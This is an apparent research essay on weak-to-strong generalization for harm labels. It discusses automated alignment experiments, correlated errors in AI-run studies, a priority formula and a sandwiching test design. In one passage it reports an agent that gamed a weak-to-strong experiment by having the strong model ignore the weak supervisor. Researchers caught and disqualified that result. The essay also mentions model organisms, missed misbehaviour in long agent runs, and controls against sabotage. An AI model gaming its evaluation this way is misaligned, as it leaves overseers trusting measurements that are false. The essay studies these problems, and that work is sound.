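If optimists are right, most errors in harm labels come from unclear standards, haste and carelessness, and developers already know how to reduce these. They can write a rubric for each kind of request, ask raters separate questions instead of one overall question, and pay for more time on hard cases. They can then train classifiers on the improved labels and plant known harmful examples to see how many the classifiers miss, and none of these steps requires a model to outdo its supervisor.

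Weak-to-strong researchers could then turn to qualities that people find harder to check, such as honesty and the soundness of difficult research. Honesty would help with harm too, because people who can recognise a harm still need to know what happened. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recommends training models to report their intentions and knowledge truthfully. Models often reveal these in their written reasoning, but he thinks they would do so in general only by an accident of training.

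The optimists' plan got some support in August 2026 from an Anthropic experiment in which Claude trained models to do better on public safety benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten known failures. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was calculated like PGR, but with the model's original benchmark results as the starting point and perfect results as the ceiling.

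The researchers combined these scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 53%. This stopped agents from doing well by improving on only one benchmark.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. Twenty-eight safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise methods. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents did better on all seven failures that the human proposals covered. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

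The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. People could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The trained models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the researchers' check for lost ability could reliably detect only larger drops.

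Even so, once somebody can measure a failure, reducing it may now take little time or money. Wen and colleagues had already concluded from their weak-to-strong experiment that designing evaluations was replacing coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck. Leike seems to value PGR for the same reason. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable. His team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks. His best guess is that the ones it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods had little to improve.

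A measure is useful only if people can trust it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. A high PGR obtained this way would not have been evidence of learning from weak supervision.

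Besides measurement, a lack of earlier research may also be a bottleneck. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. A newly discovered harm would have no benchmark and perhaps no literature on how to treat it.

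### If people miss the harms that matter

Pessimists can accept all these results but reply that they concern failures people have already recognised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them.

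On this view, weak-to-strong research should start with tests of such failures, before anyone needs the answers. Researchers can give a supervisor the weaknesses real overseers would have.

For dangers that only experts recognise, lay people could label the training examples while experts provide the correct answers. For slow harms, supervisors could judge a user's first week of conversations, and researchers could find the correct answers by comparing groups of users a year later. A student model trained on the first-week judgements would succeed if it predicted the later harm better than those judgements did. The trial would have to start a year before researchers need the correct answers.

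For agents, researchers could plant side effects in a run, then give a supervisor ten minutes to judge it from the log and the agent's own report. The runs should be long, because Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of serious misbehaviour it later found in agent runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Most of Hubinger's recommendations suit this view, although he is concerned with misaligned AI in general, not only harmful outputs. He wants more interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Behaviour gets harder to judge as models become more capable, but he sees no equally basic reason why their internal workings must get harder to judge too. He also wants researchers to build "model organisms", models with a deliberately created flaw. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can tell whether a method finds or removes it. For harmlessness,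 they might train a model to approve one class of dangerous answers and see whether other teams can identify that class.

Hubinger's list also includes a science of generalization, including weak-to-strong research, to predict from a model's training how it will behave where nobody can check. He wants scalable oversight methods that don't rely on people to supply correct answers, and training that gives a model a good character stable enough to withstand other pressures. As a backup, he recommends controls that make it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage research. The aim is a training process that developers can trust to work the first time, because they may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did.

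### Different priorities for different harms

A developer doesn't have to adopt one view for everything. People may judge insults well, miss the side effects of a week-long agent run, and judge medical advice well only if they are doctors. A simple rule for comparing such domains is

$$\text{priority} = p \times h \times t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that human judgement fails in the domain, $h$ is the harm at stake if it does, and $t$ is the chance that research helps. With invented numbers, the rule might give:

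| Domain | $p$ | $h$ | $t$ | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms | 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harms that only experts see | 0.5 | 100 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Harms that only experts see, if research is less promising | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

If the chance $t$ that research on harms only experts see will help is 5%, that research ranks well ahead of research on everyday harms. If $t$ is 0.5%, research on everyday harms ranks first. The two rank equally when $t$ is 0.6%, and nobody can estimate a small chance of success precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 0.6%.

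Optimists might lower $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the same as for everyday harms, but research on expert-only harms would still score 0.1 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is more than 0.3. They would have to put $p$ below 0.06 to reverse the order. So two people can disagree considerably about human competence and still fund the same work. Their choices also depend on tractability, meaning how likely the research is to succeed, so they might fund different work despite agreeing about competence if one of them thinks the research is hopeless.

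Lead time also matters, because research helps only if it is ready before the harm occurs. Suppose a method for expert-only harms has a 10% chance of working and, if researchers start now, a 50% chance of being ready in time. Then $t$ is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If waiting two years cuts the chance of being ready to 5%, $t$ falls to 0.005, and the value of a project falls from 2.5 to 0.25. Delaying work on everyday harms loses less if agents can find a fix within hours, though people suffer the harm in the meantime.

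The rule doesn't account for companies' commercial reasons to reduce everyday harms. Customers complain about these harms, so extra research money may change less there than the table suggests. The rule also ignores the possibility that a method developed for one domain may work in another. Honesty research could be valuable for this reason, since truthful reports would help overseers in most domains, though an AI can't report a danger it hasn't noticed.

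Waiting might also make the research easier. Leike argues that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field. If people could solve the problem, this model could too, and probably faster. Anyone who expects such a model soon has less reason to start slow projects today.

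Hubinger also favours automating the research, but not waiting for it. People will probably still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, and they may have to solve some of those problems before they can trust an automated researcher. They also can't tell whether it is doing well on a problem they have never worked on, and a race between developers might leave the automated researcher too little time.

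### When many studies share one mistake

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. This is a further problem with handing over the research, and it also affects the optimists' plan to turn weak-to-strong methods towards research that is hard to check.

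Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine many studies into one estimate of how likely the model is to be pursuing hidden aims. Suppose ten studies each suggest that it isn't, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least one in 20. Even if every study was done carefully and its uncertainty reported honestly, a developer who treated the errors as independent would underestimate this chance by a factor of about 500,000.

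People share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be a bigger problem in AI research. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, produce more work than anyone can review, and eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

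Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. This would expose lucky results, but copies of a model that share a false assumption will replicate each other's errors. A related comment under *Alignment is not solved* argues that an agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't isolate the doubtful ones and check only those.

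Chen and colleagues reply that their experiment was comparatively safe to automate, because they used a benchmark rather than fallible human judgment to tell whether a method worked. That seems right for the ten failures. But somebody still has to choose the benchmarks and decide whether good scores mean the model is safe to release. The same group had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents had been working to improve the score on that audit, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

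Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and nobody knows how strongly the errors of automated researchers are correlated. But if the argument is right, optimists can't avoid the dispute about harm by moving to harder research. Estimating whether a model is safe to release is itself a judgement about harm, and people may make it badly even if they recognise every harmful reply.

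### A sandwiching test for harmlessness

The priority rule requires a value for $p$, and where people are confidently wrong, they can't estimate it by asking themselves how often they fail. Sandwiching, a design Bowman and colleagues took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, offers a way to measure it. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people must then get the model to do the task reliably without help from the experts.

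For example, researchers with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. They try different methods until they are convinced one has worked. Doctors examine the model's advice only after that. If the advice is bad, the researchers revise their approach and start again. The eventual aim is a method that works the first time, so that people could use it in fields where no expert is good enough to check.

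Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was easier than this. Participants could question the model but not retrain it, existing answer keys took the place of experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. They never had to decide whether their method was reliable enough. On the exam questions, the model's help raised participants' confidence from 54% to 80%, but they answered only 75% of the questions correctly. On the 84 questions where four participants' combined confidence was as high as the scale allowed, they got 81% right and 16 questions wrong.

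A test for harmlessness could concentrate on errors like those 16. It might go as follows.

1. **Experts label the cases.** Researchers collect 2,000 AI answers and agent logs from fields where experts can recognise harm and lay people might not, such as drug interactions, household wiring and server maintenance. Experts label them independently, and the researchers keep only cases on which they agree. Nobody else sees these labels.
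2. **Lay supervisors judge the same kind of material.** They label a separate set of training cases and state how confident they are. Some work alone, some have more time, and some have an AI to help.
3. **Researchers train the student.** They train a strong model on the lay labels, and a copy of it on expert labels to find the ceiling. The student should not have had safety training already, or it may simply repeat what other experts taught it.
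4. **The team commits itself.** Before anyone opens the expert labels for the 2,000 test cases, the team chooses the training method it would use in a real product and says how many harms it expects the model to miss.
5. **Researchers score the missed harms separately.** A fresh group of lay supervisors judges the test cases. The harms that most of them miss are probably systematic errors.

The separate score is needed because PGR can hide the result. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 cases are harmful, and that the lay supervisors miss 60 of these and wrongly flag 140 harmless cases. They are right 90% of the time. The model trained on expert labels is right 98% of the time. Two students might then each make 80 errors:

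| | Missed harms corrected (of 60) | False alarms corrected (of 140) | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0 | 120 | 96% | 0.75 |
| Student B | 45 | 75 | 96% | 0.75 |

Student A has only learned to raise fewer false alarms than its supervisors, whereas student B recognises most of the harms they can't see. Researchers would also have to report each student's false alarms, because a student that flagged everything would catch all 60.

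The possible results favour different views and different spending.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Lay supervisors miss few harms, or say they are unsure about those they miss | The optimists: spend on clear rules and on sending doubtful cases to experts |
| They miss many, but find them with more time or AI help | The optimists, as long as developers pay for that time and help |
| They miss many with confidence, and the student flags most of them | The pessimists about human judgement, and good reason to fund weak-to-strong research on harm |
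| They miss many with confidence, and so does the student | The pessimists again, but with money going first to experts, better records and limits on what agents may do |

The answers would probably differ between wiring and server logs, so each domain could have its own value of $p$. The test would also give some evidence about $t$, because it would show whether current training methods recover any of the missed harms. If a student flagged none of 60 such harms, researchers could be fairly sure that it would catch fewer than about 5% of similar ones.

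The amount of expert work seems manageable. At the pace of the experts who scored answers for SciHazard, 2,000 cases would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Having experts label the training cases would take more time. Planted side effects would take less time to label, since whoever planted them already knows the answer.

Success still wouldn't show that a student can find dangers that experts miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by using research problems that people solved only after a model's training data ends. For harm, researchers could use safety warnings about medicines. They would give doctors and a model only the evidence available before a warning, have the doctors supervise the model, and keep the warning as the hidden answer. The doctors would then have the role that lay people had in the other test. Suitable warnings are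 probably rare, and the doctors would need to be unaware of them.
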